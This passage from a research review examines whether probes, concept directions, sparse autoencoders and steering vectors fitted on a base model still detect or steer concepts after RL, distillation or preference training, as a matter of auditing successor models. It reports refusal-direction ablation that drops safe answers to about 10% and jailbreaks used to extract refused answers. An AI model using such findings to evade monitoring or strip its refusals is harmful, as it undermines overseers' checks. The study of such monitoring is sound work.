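Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations makes a change in spread look like a rotation. If the class difference is (1, 1) in both models but the second coordinate's standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the rescaled difference becomes (1, 0.5) and seems to have turned by about 18 degrees. Using the base model's standard deviations for both models avoids this and matches how a transferred probe works, since the probe keeps the base model's scaling. In Tsatsos's data, the two methods differed by at most 0.013 at the layers used for the probes, but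 the gap could be larger for a successor whose spread changed more.

Probe weights and class differences convert between scaled and raw units in opposite ways. If a probe divides a coordinate by 20 before applying its weight, its weight on the raw coordinate is 20 times smaller than its weight on the scaled one, while the class difference is 20 times larger in raw units. The angle between a weight vector in one set of units and a class difference in the other has no useful meaning.

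Two models can behave identically but have different activation coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. If the output layer has an offset, the activations can also differ by a constant shift. The linear map can stretch and rotate the space, so the cosine between the two models' directions for the same concept can be low. This is less of a concern for an RL successor, which starts from the base model's coordinates. The theorem covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect middle layers to have weaker or only approximate symmetries.

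The whole space may still have partly reorganised, and a single cosine can't distinguish this from a movement specific to one concept. Nabi lists this as a limitation and says that telling the two apart would require a comparison with directions unrelated to the task. Tsatsos made such a comparison with 38 control directions. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", whether it had a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Distillation turned the harmfulness direction about as much as it turned most of the controls. The old probe loses separation whether or not the other directions also turn, but if they all turned together, there is no reason to think training acted on harmfulness in particular.

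### Measuring the noise

A direction fitted on a few hundred prompts contains sampling error, so two fits on different prompts would disagree even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose the harmful and harmless classes form round clouds that vary in 100 dimensions, with a *d′* of 2.09, and the direction is fitted on two separate samples of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The error in each estimated class difference has an average squared length of 100 × (1/200 + 1/250), or 0.9, in units of *σ*², compared with 4.36 for the true difference. The expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly 4.36/(4.36 + 0.9), or 0.83, which is an apparent rotation of 34 degrees without any training.

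An auditor can measure this error by splitting the labelled prompts at random into two halves, fitting a direction on each half in the base model and taking the cosine between them. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable. Directions fitted on halves are noisier than directions fitted on the full set, so their cosine *r* is lower and would be about 0.71 in the example. The formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*) converts this to the 0.83 expected between directions fitted on two full-size samples.

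To compare the successor fairly with the base model, the auditor should fit the base direction on one half of the prompts and the successor's direction on the other half. If the cosine between them is about as high as the cosine between base directions fitted on the two halves, there is no evidence that the direction moved. Using the same prompts for both models hides sampling error, because the two fits share much of it, which raises the cosine. If the successor's activations hardly changed, the cosine will then be close to 1 even if the direction is poorly measured.

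Tsatsos applied a split-half correction with 200 random splits to the class-mean directions. It changed no cosine by more than 0.03, so noise explains little of their rotation. Tsatsos did not apply this correction to fitted probes. The cosines between the base and distilled models' probe weight vectors were 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the class-mean directions. Nobody measured how much two probes fitted on the same model would differ, so Tsatsos treats the probe cosines as a lower bound on agreement, not a measurement of rotation.

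## What happened when concept directions were compared before and after RL?

Three studies recomputed a concept direction after RL and measured how far it had turned from the original. It turned by at most 2.6 degrees in Tsatsos's four models, by 5 to 6 degrees in the two models that Xia and colleagues trained, and by 63 degrees on average in the one model that Nabi examined. All seven models were trained with RL on maths, so the training method and subject alone don't predict the angle.

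### Four models that barely changed

Tsatsos's preliminary run included one RL successor for each of the four base models, which have 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. All four successors came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a 2025 project that applied RL to pretrained models without SFT first. Tsatsos ran the XSTest prompts through both models of each pair. A prompt's activations in the two models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the relative distance between them was 0.6% to 1.8%.

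The harmful-request direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original, a turn of at most 2.6 degrees. Tsatsos also applied the base model's probe unchanged to the successors, and its AUC changed by at most 0.002. The XSTest prompts form 50,000 pairs of an unsafe and a safe prompt, so if the AUC covered all of them, the change would be at most about 100 pairs.

The direction could have turned much more even though the activations moved little. For example, if the gap between the class means is 5% of an activation's length, and RL had moved only the harmful class, by 1.8% of that length and at right angles to the gap, the direction would have turned by 20 degrees. It turned far less. Unless the gap is much wider than 5%, most of the movement must have been common to both classes, or have differed between prompts and averaged out.

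Tsatsos was right to leave these models out of a study of survival, but an auditor can still learn something from them because they are ordinary public RL models and the old probe worked on all four. For three of the four base models, Tsatsos used the only SimpleRL-Zoo release, so those releases could not have been chosen for giving favourable results.

These results call for caution because all four successors come from one project with one training recipe. Tsatsos notes that the run is less fully recorded than the main study, and the records don't show which of three SimpleRL-Zoo releases it used for the 7-billion-weight model. It is also unclear from the appendix whether the run rescaled the activations, and the cosines are unreliable without rescaling. The AUC does not have this problem, and it also barely changed.

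### A turn of 63 degrees

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained from it with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Nabi used 400 prompts of similar length. Half were maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and half were trivia questions. In both models, Nabi recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in all 28 layers and computed the difference between the mean activations for maths and trivia prompts.

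The cosine similarity between the concept directions before and after RL averaged 0.453 across layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.173 (80 degrees) near layer 15, and then partly recovered. The weight vectors of probes fitted separately to each model had almost the same average cosine similarity, 0.445. Representation drift rose from 0.013 at layer 1 to 0.511 at layer 28.

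Nabi writes that the direction's rotation matches the general drift, but the match is only rough. Drift was largest in the last layer, where the direction had partly recovered. An auditor who used drift to decide which layers to distrust would therefore choose the wrong ones.

New probes fitted on the GRPO model still had an AUC of 1.00. Their accuracy at the best layer was 0.995, compared with 0.9975 for the base model, a difference of one prompt out of 400. This is weak evidence that RL preserved a concept of reasoning, because word frequencies alone separate these prompts almost as well. A probe could be nearly perfect on any model that represents the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions.

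Nabi never applied the base model's probe unchanged to the GRPO model, so the study doesn't show whether an auditor's old probe would have failed. The cosine rule gives a rough estimate if we assume the two classes form round clouds with a *d′* of 5.5. A probe fitted on the model itself would then have an AUC of 0.99995. A probe at 63 degrees to the ideal direction would have a *d′* of 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96, and one at 80 degrees would have an AUC of 0.75. The old probe might therefore have worked tolerably in most layers and badly in the middle ones, where auditors often place their probes. Its offset could also have failed, since the activations had drifted so far.

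### DiRL's own measurement

The direction that separates reasoning from recall comes from *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models* (2025), which proposes that a model solves problems with general rules when a certain linear feature is active and with memorised patterns when it is not. Xia and colleagues turned this idea into a training signal.

Their method, DiRL, takes the model's average activation over each response and projects it onto the direction. DiRL classes the response as reasoning if the result is positive and as memorisation otherwise. A reasoning response earns a bonus if it would change the model in a way that the other reasoning responses would not. A memorisation response loses reward, and the loss is larger when its effect on the model is less like that of the reasoning responses. If the direction had stopped separating reasoning from memorisation during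 training, DiRL would have been rewarding the wrong responses.

Nabi describes the direction's stability as "assumed but not directly tested" by a design like this. Xia and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and recomputing the direction at each saved checkpoint. By the end of training, the direction had turned 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 degrees in the larger one.

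They also used the original direction, without refitting it, to classify prompts by each checkpoint's activations. Accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger one. This is close to the transfer test missing from Nabi's study. It is also harder than Nabi's test, because both classes include MATH problems, which GPT-4o had sorted by how much reasoning they need, so vocabulary alone is less help in telling the classes apart. Accuracy could have fallen well below 0.926.

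Xia and colleagues measured only the final layer, so their result doesn't cover the middle layers, where Nabi's direction turned most. They seem to have measured the angle during DiRL training, in which the direction shapes the reward, and they give no angle for ordinary GRPO. They credit the KL penalty with keeping the direction stable but report no run without the penalty. Their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of what Miahi and Belilovsky treat as typical for RL, may also have kept it stable.

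The 4-billion-weight model scored 83.0% on 500 MATH problems after training with DiRL, compared with 77.4% after plain GRPO. This improvement is not evidence of stability either. Nabi points out that a fixed direction can be a useful training signal even if it no longer matches the model's own direction at the end of training.

### Which differences between the studies could matter

One natural explanation is the choice of concept. RL on maths is unlikely to change how a model represents harmful requests, but it may well change how it represents maths problems. If the representations of maths prompts shift and those of trivia prompts don't, the difference between their means changes direction. Nabi's prompt pool also contained 7,473 GSM8K problems, the size of that dataset's training split, so the GRPO run had probably trained on many of the problems used in the comparison.

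The DiRL measurement counts against this explanation. Xia and colleagues compared reasoning with recall, used RL on maths, and took some of their reasoning prompts from the training problems, but their direction turned less than a tenth as much as Nabi's. So training on the skill that defines the concept is not enough to produce a large turn.

Tsatsos and Nabi also handled prompts differently. Tsatsos fed in raw text and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, while Nabi put each prompt into a template and used only the last token. In a chat template, the model begins its answer right after that token, so RL that changes how answers begin might have its largest effect there. The GRPO run did train the model to put its reasoning between tags and end with a bare number. But Xia and colleagues also used the last prompt token and found little rotation, so token position alone can't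 explain the gap.

Nabi's cosines use raw activations, which Tsatsos found unreliable, so they could be too high or too low. In all four of Tsatsos's distilled models, though, the average raw cosine was higher than the rescaled one. If the same holds for Qwen3-0.6B, rescaling would make Nabi's angle larger.

Model size might explain part of the difference. Smaller models tend to have denser RL updates, and Nabi's model is the smallest of the seven. Concept directions also turned slightly more in Xia and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight model than in their 4-billion-weight one, which is consistent with an effect of size. Size could explain the whole difference only if the effect grew tenfold as models shrank from 1.7 to 0.6 billion weights.

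The amount of training is harder to compare. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, which describes Nabi's checkpoint, lists the final version as checkpoint 180, which presumably means 180 training steps. The developer measured 56.33% on the GSM8K test before training and 60.65% after it, a gain of about 57 correct answers out of 1,319. The card also lists a score of 59.59% that others had published for the model before this training, so the true gain may be closer to one point. It doesn't give the learning rate. A high one could have moved the weights a long way in 180 steps, but the modest gain doesn't suggest that the model changed drastically.

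### Which model did Nabi use as the base?

Another possibility is that Nabi's comparison covers more than the GRPO run. Qwen publishes a pretrained model of this size, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a version post-trained to answer questions and write out its reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi calls the comparison model a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either model.

The model card lists Qwen3-0.6B as the parent of the GRPO checkpoint, as does *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025), a page from Featherless, which hosts the model. The pretrained version has a separate entry, which Hugging Face's *grpo output* lists as the parent of a different GRPO run. If Nabi used the pretrained version, the 63 degrees include the effects of all of Qwen's post-training, and the GRPO run may have contributed only a small part.

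The size of the drift is the best reason to suspect this. Nabi's drift averaged 0.241 across layers. In the run that included the SimpleRL-Zoo models, Tsatsos found average activation cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 for the four distilled models, a drift of 0.04 to 0.21. Each distilled model had gone through SFT on 800,000 examples from a stronger model, so it would be surprising if about 180 steps of GRPO had moved activations further. Even at layer 1, Nabi's drift of 0.013 is more than 60 times the largest average drift in Tsatsos's four RL models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers, prompts and model sizes.

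There is also evidence that Nabi used the correct parent model. He had earlier released a GRPO checkpoint, and its Hugging Face page, *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, lists the "Base Model" as Qwen3-0.6B, the post-trained version. If "base" means the same thing in his paper, the comparison is sound and the large turn needs another explanation.

A "custom implementation" could create differences. Tsatsos notes that a widely used software library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, but all other layers' activations without it. If Nabi's code recorded the last layer before that step for one model and after it for the other, the last layer would appear to drift even if nothing had changed. But this couldn't produce the turn near layer 15.

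Anyone can identify the GRPO checkpoint's parent by downloading the three sets of weights and subtracting, since the checkpoint should be much closer to its true parent than to the other model. Repeating Nabi's measurement with that parent would show how much of the 63 degrees is due to GRPO. Nabi's result shows that a direction can turn a long way while a refitted probe stays perfect, but for now it isn't reliable evidence of how far RL turns directions.

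### Preference training

Many released models go through preference training, such as DPO, instead of or in addition to RL on maths. Its effect is hard to isolate by comparing public base and chat models, because they usually differ by SFT as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* by training Llama-3.1-8B themselves, with the same starting model and test examples for every method.

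The researchers studied two unwanted behaviours, repeating text in a loop and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they fitted a classifier to select MLP units whose activity predicts it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the few directions along which these units vary most when the behaviour occurs, and measured the average angle between the subspaces these directions span before and after training.

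Wang and colleagues used DPO both to strengthen and to weaken each behaviour. The repetition subspace turned by 3.6 degrees when DPO strengthened the behaviour and 7.2 degrees when it weakened it. The sycophancy subspace turned by 10.1 and 9.7 degrees, respectively. The average was 7.6 degrees, compared with 25.1 degrees for SFT on the same behaviours.

They also tested how well the old subspace separated examples with and without the behaviour in the trained model. After DPO, its separability was between 99.5% and 110% of the new subspace's. The ratio can exceed 100% because the method chooses subspaces by how much the activations vary in them, not by how well they separate the classes.

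This supports the view that preference training leaves the directions for a behaviour largely intact even when it targets that behaviour. This evidence is less direct than the RL results because the subspaces describe selected MLP units, while probes usually read the residual stream. Wang and colleagues discuss DPO as an example of reward optimisation in general, but the controlled runs included no method in which the model learns from its own answers.

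DPO had a different result when it came after SFT, leaving the subspaces 29 to 36 degrees away from those of the original model, further than after SFT alone. A final stage of preference training therefore doesn't bring a model back towards its pretrained version. An auditor using a probe from before SFT has to allow for the changes from both stages.

Studies of released models support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions at layer 15 through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released intermediate versions. The directions changed sharply between the pretrained and SFT models, but those from the SFT, DPO and final Instruct models were all close to one another. The post is exploratory, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it. It describes the cosines in words and a heat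 map without listing them.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the pretrained model's refusal direction, which separates requests a model declines from those it answers, has very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both the SFT and the instruction-tuned model. Because the SFT model already differed this much, the result is not evidence that RL or preference training changed the direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal directions across post-training methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Tsatsos cites it as evidence that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism. Refusal may be less stable than other concepts because post-training is often meant to change it.

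The table lists the four comparisons in which RL or DPO was the only training between the two models, or was meant to be.

| Study | Models and training | Concept | Turn | Did the old direction still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Four models of 7 to 32 billion weights, RL on maths | Harmful requests | At most 2.6° | Yes, the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, RL on maths | Reasoning or recall | 5.75° and 4.86° | Yes, accuracy went from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model |
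| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B, RL on maths, base model uncertain | Reasoning or recall | 63° on average | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Repetition and sycophancy | 3.6° to 10.1° (subspaces of MLP units) | Yes, the old subspace separated the classes about as well as the new one |

None of the four covers deception or truthfulness, which are harder to label than harmful requests and which auditors may care about more.

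### Were the updates sparse?

These comparisons can't show that sparse updates keep directions stable, because none of the four studies reports how many weights changed in its models. Tsatsos did not count changed weights in the SimpleRL-Zoo models, and Nabi measured only activations.

The model card for Nabi's checkpoint lists its weights in 32-bit format, so the file probably still contains small updates that rounding to bf16 would have erased. An exact comparison of the weights before and after RL might find that nearly all of them had changed. Rounding both models to bf16 before counting the changed weights would give a figure comparable to the published ones.

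The DPO runs are the most interesting case for the sparsity argument because their updates may have been dense. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO can produce dense updates in models that have skipped SFT, and Wang and colleagues also ran DPO directly on a pretrained model. Yet the subspaces turned by only 7.6 degrees on average. If a count of the changed weights confirmed that the updates were dense, this would be an example of a dense update that left the geometry of a behaviour mostly intact.

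A low learning rate could produce both sparse updates and stable directions without either causing the other. By Miahi and Belilovsky's rule, a single step at the rate Xia and colleagues used can typically change a weight's stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.00013. Small steps would also limit how far the activations move, whether or not the trainer rounds the weights afterwards.

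Researchers could test whether sparser updates rotate concept directions less by using models whose update sparsity is already known, such as Tulu 3, Eurus and DeepSeekMath. They could compute a harmfulness or truthfulness direction for each model and its starting checkpoint, then compare how far the direction rotated.

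## Do dense updates damage concept directions more?

If concept directions survive because updates are sparse, probes trained on the original model should fail on a successor whose training changed nearly every weight. This can be tested on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which the company trained using only SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with its base model and found only 2.8% of the weights unchanged.

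Tsatsos's main experiment applied old probes to four models from this series, all larger than the 1.5-billion-weight model. Tsatsos didn't count the changed weights in any of the four, but their updates are very probably dense, since every SFT run that Zhu and colleagues measured left at most 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Comparing the public files would give the exact figures.

### Eight successors and no refitting

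Tsatsos tested two successors of each base model, the distilled model and the chat model that the base model's developer released. The chat models' updates are probably dense too, because instruction tuning normally includes SFT.

The 450 XSTest prompts fall into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. Holding out each group in turn, Tsatsos used the other seven to choose a layer and train a probe on the base model's activations, tested the probe on the held-out group, and averaged the eight AUCs. Tsatsos then applied the probe unchanged to the successor.

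In a second test, Tsatsos used prompts from OR-Bench, a public benchmark that the probes weren't trained on. The benchmark's moderation had judged 1,319 of these prompts safe, though they sound harmful, and the other 655 toxic.

The changes in AUC in the table are for the old probe, from the base model to the successor. The "own probe's lead" is the own probe's AUC on XSTest minus the old probe's.

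| Base model | Successor | Turn of the harmful-request direction | Change in AUC, XSTest | Own probe's lead | Change in AUC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 0.006 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 0.027 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 0.033 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 0.023 | +0.024 |
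| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 0.020 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 0.025 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 0.016 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 0.010 | +0.011 |

Dense training through distillation turned the direction by 17 to 35 degrees, compared with at most 2.6 degrees for RL on the same base models. The old probes still worked about as well as before, so a probe can keep working after a dense update. The larger turn may not be due to the number of changed weights, because the distilled models learned from text that another model had written, while the RL models learned from their own answers.

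Polaris-7B-Preview, one of the models Zhu and colleagues list, would allow a closer comparison. Its developers made it by running RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of Tsatsos's distilled models, and that run left 61.7% of the weights unchanged. Applying the probe from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Polaris would show what the sparse RL update adds to the effect of the dense distillation update, but nobody seems to have done it.

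The gap in AUC between a fresh probe trained on the successor and the old probe is a better measure of the accuracy lost through reuse. On XSTest, the fresh probe beat the old one in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033, because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than their base models do. On OR-Bench, the fresh probe's lead was sometimes larger, at about 0.06 for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the old probe did better by about 0.03 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An auditor who reuses a probe therefore usually loses a little accuracy, even when the old probe's AUC holds steady.

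The samples are small. Any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups, so their results are correlated and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Even these intervals include a loss of 0.045 for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tsatsos therefore claims only that the observed accuracies are similar, not that they are equivalent.

The averages can also hide a large loss on one topic. With Llama's probe fixed at layer 17, the average loss after distillation was 0.019, but the loss on prompts about historical events was 0.125. That group has only 50 prompts, so the figure is noisy. Someone who cares mostly about one kind of request should still test on that kind.

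All four distilled models also come from a single training recipe. Another developer could use different data, a higher learning rate or more steps, and these results don't show how large the effect could be. Tsatsos fed the chat models raw text without the chat format they normally run in, so a probe could do better or worse in deployment.

### The angle was a poor guide

The own probe's lead did not grow with the angle of rotation, as it should have if rotation were what hurt the probes. The directions turned by about 35 degrees in the distilled versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the own probe's lead was 0.033 in the first and 0.006 in the second. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, they turned only half as far, and the lead was 0.025.

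That chat model's old probe lost more than the angle predicts. By the cosine rule, a turn of 17.4 degrees should leave the probe with 95% of the successor's class separation, but it kept 88%, so a small angle doesn't guarantee a small loss. Some of the gap may be noise, since the uncertainty on the 88% is at least 8 percentage points either way. Some may also be because a fitted probe needn't point along the difference of the class means.

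Under distillation, the harmful-request direction stood out little from Tsatsos's 38 control directions. In three of the four families, it turned slightly further than all 35 controls made by dividing up the prompt groups. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it turned less than any of them. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the direction for prompt length turned further than the harmful-request direction in every family.

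Tsatsos reports the controls only for the distilled models. Instruction tuning is more likely to affect the harmful-request direction specifically, because it usually includes training to refuse harmful requests. Without controls for the instruction-tuned models, we can't tell whether it does.

### Carrying a whole dictionary to the chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a broader test than a probe because it contains tens of thousands of directions rather than one. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, called features. Here "sparse" refers to the number of features active at once, not the number of model weights changed. Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, so researchers have a strong reason to reuse SAEs.

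The early evidence comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one SAE on the middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model predicted the next token, on a scale where 100% is as good as with the real activations and 0% is as bad as with all activations set to zero. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE scored 98.85% and the chat SAE 99.01%.

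Almost any sensible reconstruction scores well on this scale because its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, wrecks the model. Kissane and colleagues themselves call that baseline very unrealistic. The gap is clearer in the share of the activations' variance that the SAEs explained, which was 61% for the base SAE and 69% for the chat SAE.

The base SAE couldn't reconstruct activations with unusually large norms, and the errors spread to later layers, so these activations also had to be left out. They made up under 1% of the total and came mostly from line breaks and the marker that opens a text. Training the base SAE on a further 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the problem, whereas training an SAE from scratch took 800 million. If the same holds for other tools, a short update may be better than reusing them unchanged or training new ones.

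The base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model, scoring 25% where the chat SAE scored 99%. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights, which differ between the base and chat versions by an unusually large amount compared with other fine-tuned models. That agrees with the mathematics of a single layer, where the size of a weight change limits its effect. But this is only one model, and nobody tested whether shrinking the weight change would restore transfer.

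The size of a weight update may not reliably predict damage in general either. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that training runs that move the weights a similar total distance can differ widely in how much of the model's broad ability they preserve.

### Old features in new places

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the SAE test on six newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variance that the base SAE failed to explain. This share rose by about 5% when they switched the base model's input from ordinary pretraining text to chat conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when they also switched to the chat model.

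More than half of the loss therefore came from the change of text. An auditor who runs an old tool only on the new model and the new text will attribute the whole loss to training. Running the same text through the base model shows how much of the loss came from the text instead.

The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in any of these tests. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversation data in Qwen's pretraining, which would make the base model resemble its chat version. Three of Tsatsos's four families are Qwen2.5 models, so some of their good transfer may be specific to Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B, the only other family, had the largest XSTest loss after distillation, but that loss was only 0.011, which is too small to support a conclusion.

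SAEs can transfer even where the activations change. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both models of each pair and found that the two activations had a cosine below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations on these tokens fairly well, but it used different features than it did for the base model's activations.

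The number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses up to 100 features, so roughly 18 to 67 of them were active in both models. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, in which the old directions remain useful but become active in different contexts.

Feature drift can change which features an auditor finds, and the reconstruction score wouldn't reveal this. Galichin and colleagues looked for refusal features in Gemma-2-2B by picking the 64 that were most active on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, using the same SAE. Only five features appeared in both lists.

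They then combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model while it answered harmful prompts. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the features picked on the chat model, but only to about 70% with those picked on the base model. The old dictionary was good enough to describe refusal in the chat model, but anyone monitoring features chosen before instruction tuning would have been watching the wrong ones.

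Researchers already use SAEs trained on a base model to study its post-trained versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to study conversations in post-trained versions. This is a reasonable way to find old features that have become more active, but it may miss a concept that training introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary of features for the base and chat-tuned models and so can show concepts shifting or emerging. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* finds that SFT on reasoning repurposes features shared by the base and finetuned models and suppresses those found only in the base model. A probe that depended on a suppressed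 feature would lose its signal, but the harmful-request probe evidently kept working.

### Concepts that the prompt doesn't show

A request for harm may be an easy concept to carry across to a successor model because it is written in the prompt, and any successor still has to represent the words it reads. Tsatsos tested how well the words alone identify harmful requests by training a classifier on the prompt's text, with no access to the model. Its AUC was 0.728 on XSTest, where the base probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where they scored 0.669 to 0.840.

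The lowest of those is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe was barely distinguishable from the word classifier there. Its gain of 0.042 after distillation is therefore weak evidence that anything deeper than vocabulary survived. The XSTest result is better evidence because the same probe beat the word classifier by 0.18 on that test.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to transfer probes for information that isn't in the prompt. They gave three base models (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B) the neutral phrase "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a political leader or an invented person. They then trained a linear probe on the activations to predict the number the base model gave when asked a question about that name, such as a country's homicide rate or an occupation's divorce rate.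 The chat versions refused such questions 63% of the time on average.

The researchers then applied the probe unchanged to the chat version's activations and compared its predictions with the chat version's answers under a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. For many attributes, the base probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe fitted on the chat model, with the clearest results for countries. It did much worse for others, especially for political leaders and invented people. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that such probes "sometimes" transfer.

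Not all of those failures are evidence that tuning damaged the old direction. In many of them, the chat model's own probe also did poorly, so there was little to transfer. The target also changed, because the probe was trained to predict the base model's answers and then scored on the chat model's. If instruction tuning changed a model's estimate of the divorce rate among pilots, the probe would mispredict the new estimate even if its direction hadn't changed.

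The successes also need some caution because the score is a correlation. Like AUC, a correlation stays the same if every prediction rises by ten points, so a probe could score well and still predict the wrong number every time.

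## Does a direction that still detects a concept still steer it?

A direction that still detects a concept may no longer steer it, because a steering vector acts through the layers above the one where it is added, and RL updates those layers too. Adding a small vector *v* to the activation *h* changes a behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing, by approximately *g·v*, where *g* is the gradient of that behaviour with respect to *h*. RL can change *g* without changing *h*, so a probe at that layer can keep exactly the same scores even though a vector added there has a weaker or different effect.

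### The best probe is not the best steering vector

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering it, even before any further training. In an invented example, harmful prompts average 1 higher than harmless ones on one activation coordinate and the same on a second. Within each class, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The second coordinate carries no information about harm on its own, but it predicts most of the noise in the first, so the best probe subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first. Its AUC is 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the difference of the class means. But a steering push of length 1 along the probe direction moves the activation by only 0.74 in the coordinate where the classes differ, compared with 1 for the difference of means, and also moves it by 0.67 in the coordinate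 where they don't.

Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions that runs from this kind of probe to the plain class difference:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹ *Δμ*

Here *Δμ* is the difference of the class means, *I* is the identity matrix, and *Σ* is the within-class covariance, which describes how coordinates vary together among texts of the same class. A very large *λ* gives *Δμ* itself. As *λ* shrinks, the direction corrects more for variation within classes. They measured *λ* in units of *τ*, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and tested 13 values from 0.001*τ* to 1,000*τ* plus *Δμ*.

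They compared directions at strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, averaged over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. The reference level was the divergence caused by pushing along the class difference by 10% of the activation's length (1% in Gemma, whose activations are far longer). They then estimated the steering effect of every other direction at the strength that caused the same divergence.

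The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Detection was best near *λ* = *τ*, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the class difference. Steering was strongest when *λ* was between 10*τ* and 316*τ*. For truthfulness, the direction at *λ* = *τ* shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the class difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the class difference, so how much steering effectiveness is lost by using a probe depends on the concept.

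Poor alignment with the class difference explains much of the gap. The directions near the probing optimum have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with it. Steering along them can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the budget, but that isn't enough to compensate.

Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. In the main runs, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the class difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was still closer to the class difference than the best direction for probing was.

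For an auditor checking an old steering vector, the cosine between the class differences before and after RL is therefore more relevant than a fitted probe's AUC, but it doesn't account for the later layers.

### Two rules for moving directions between models

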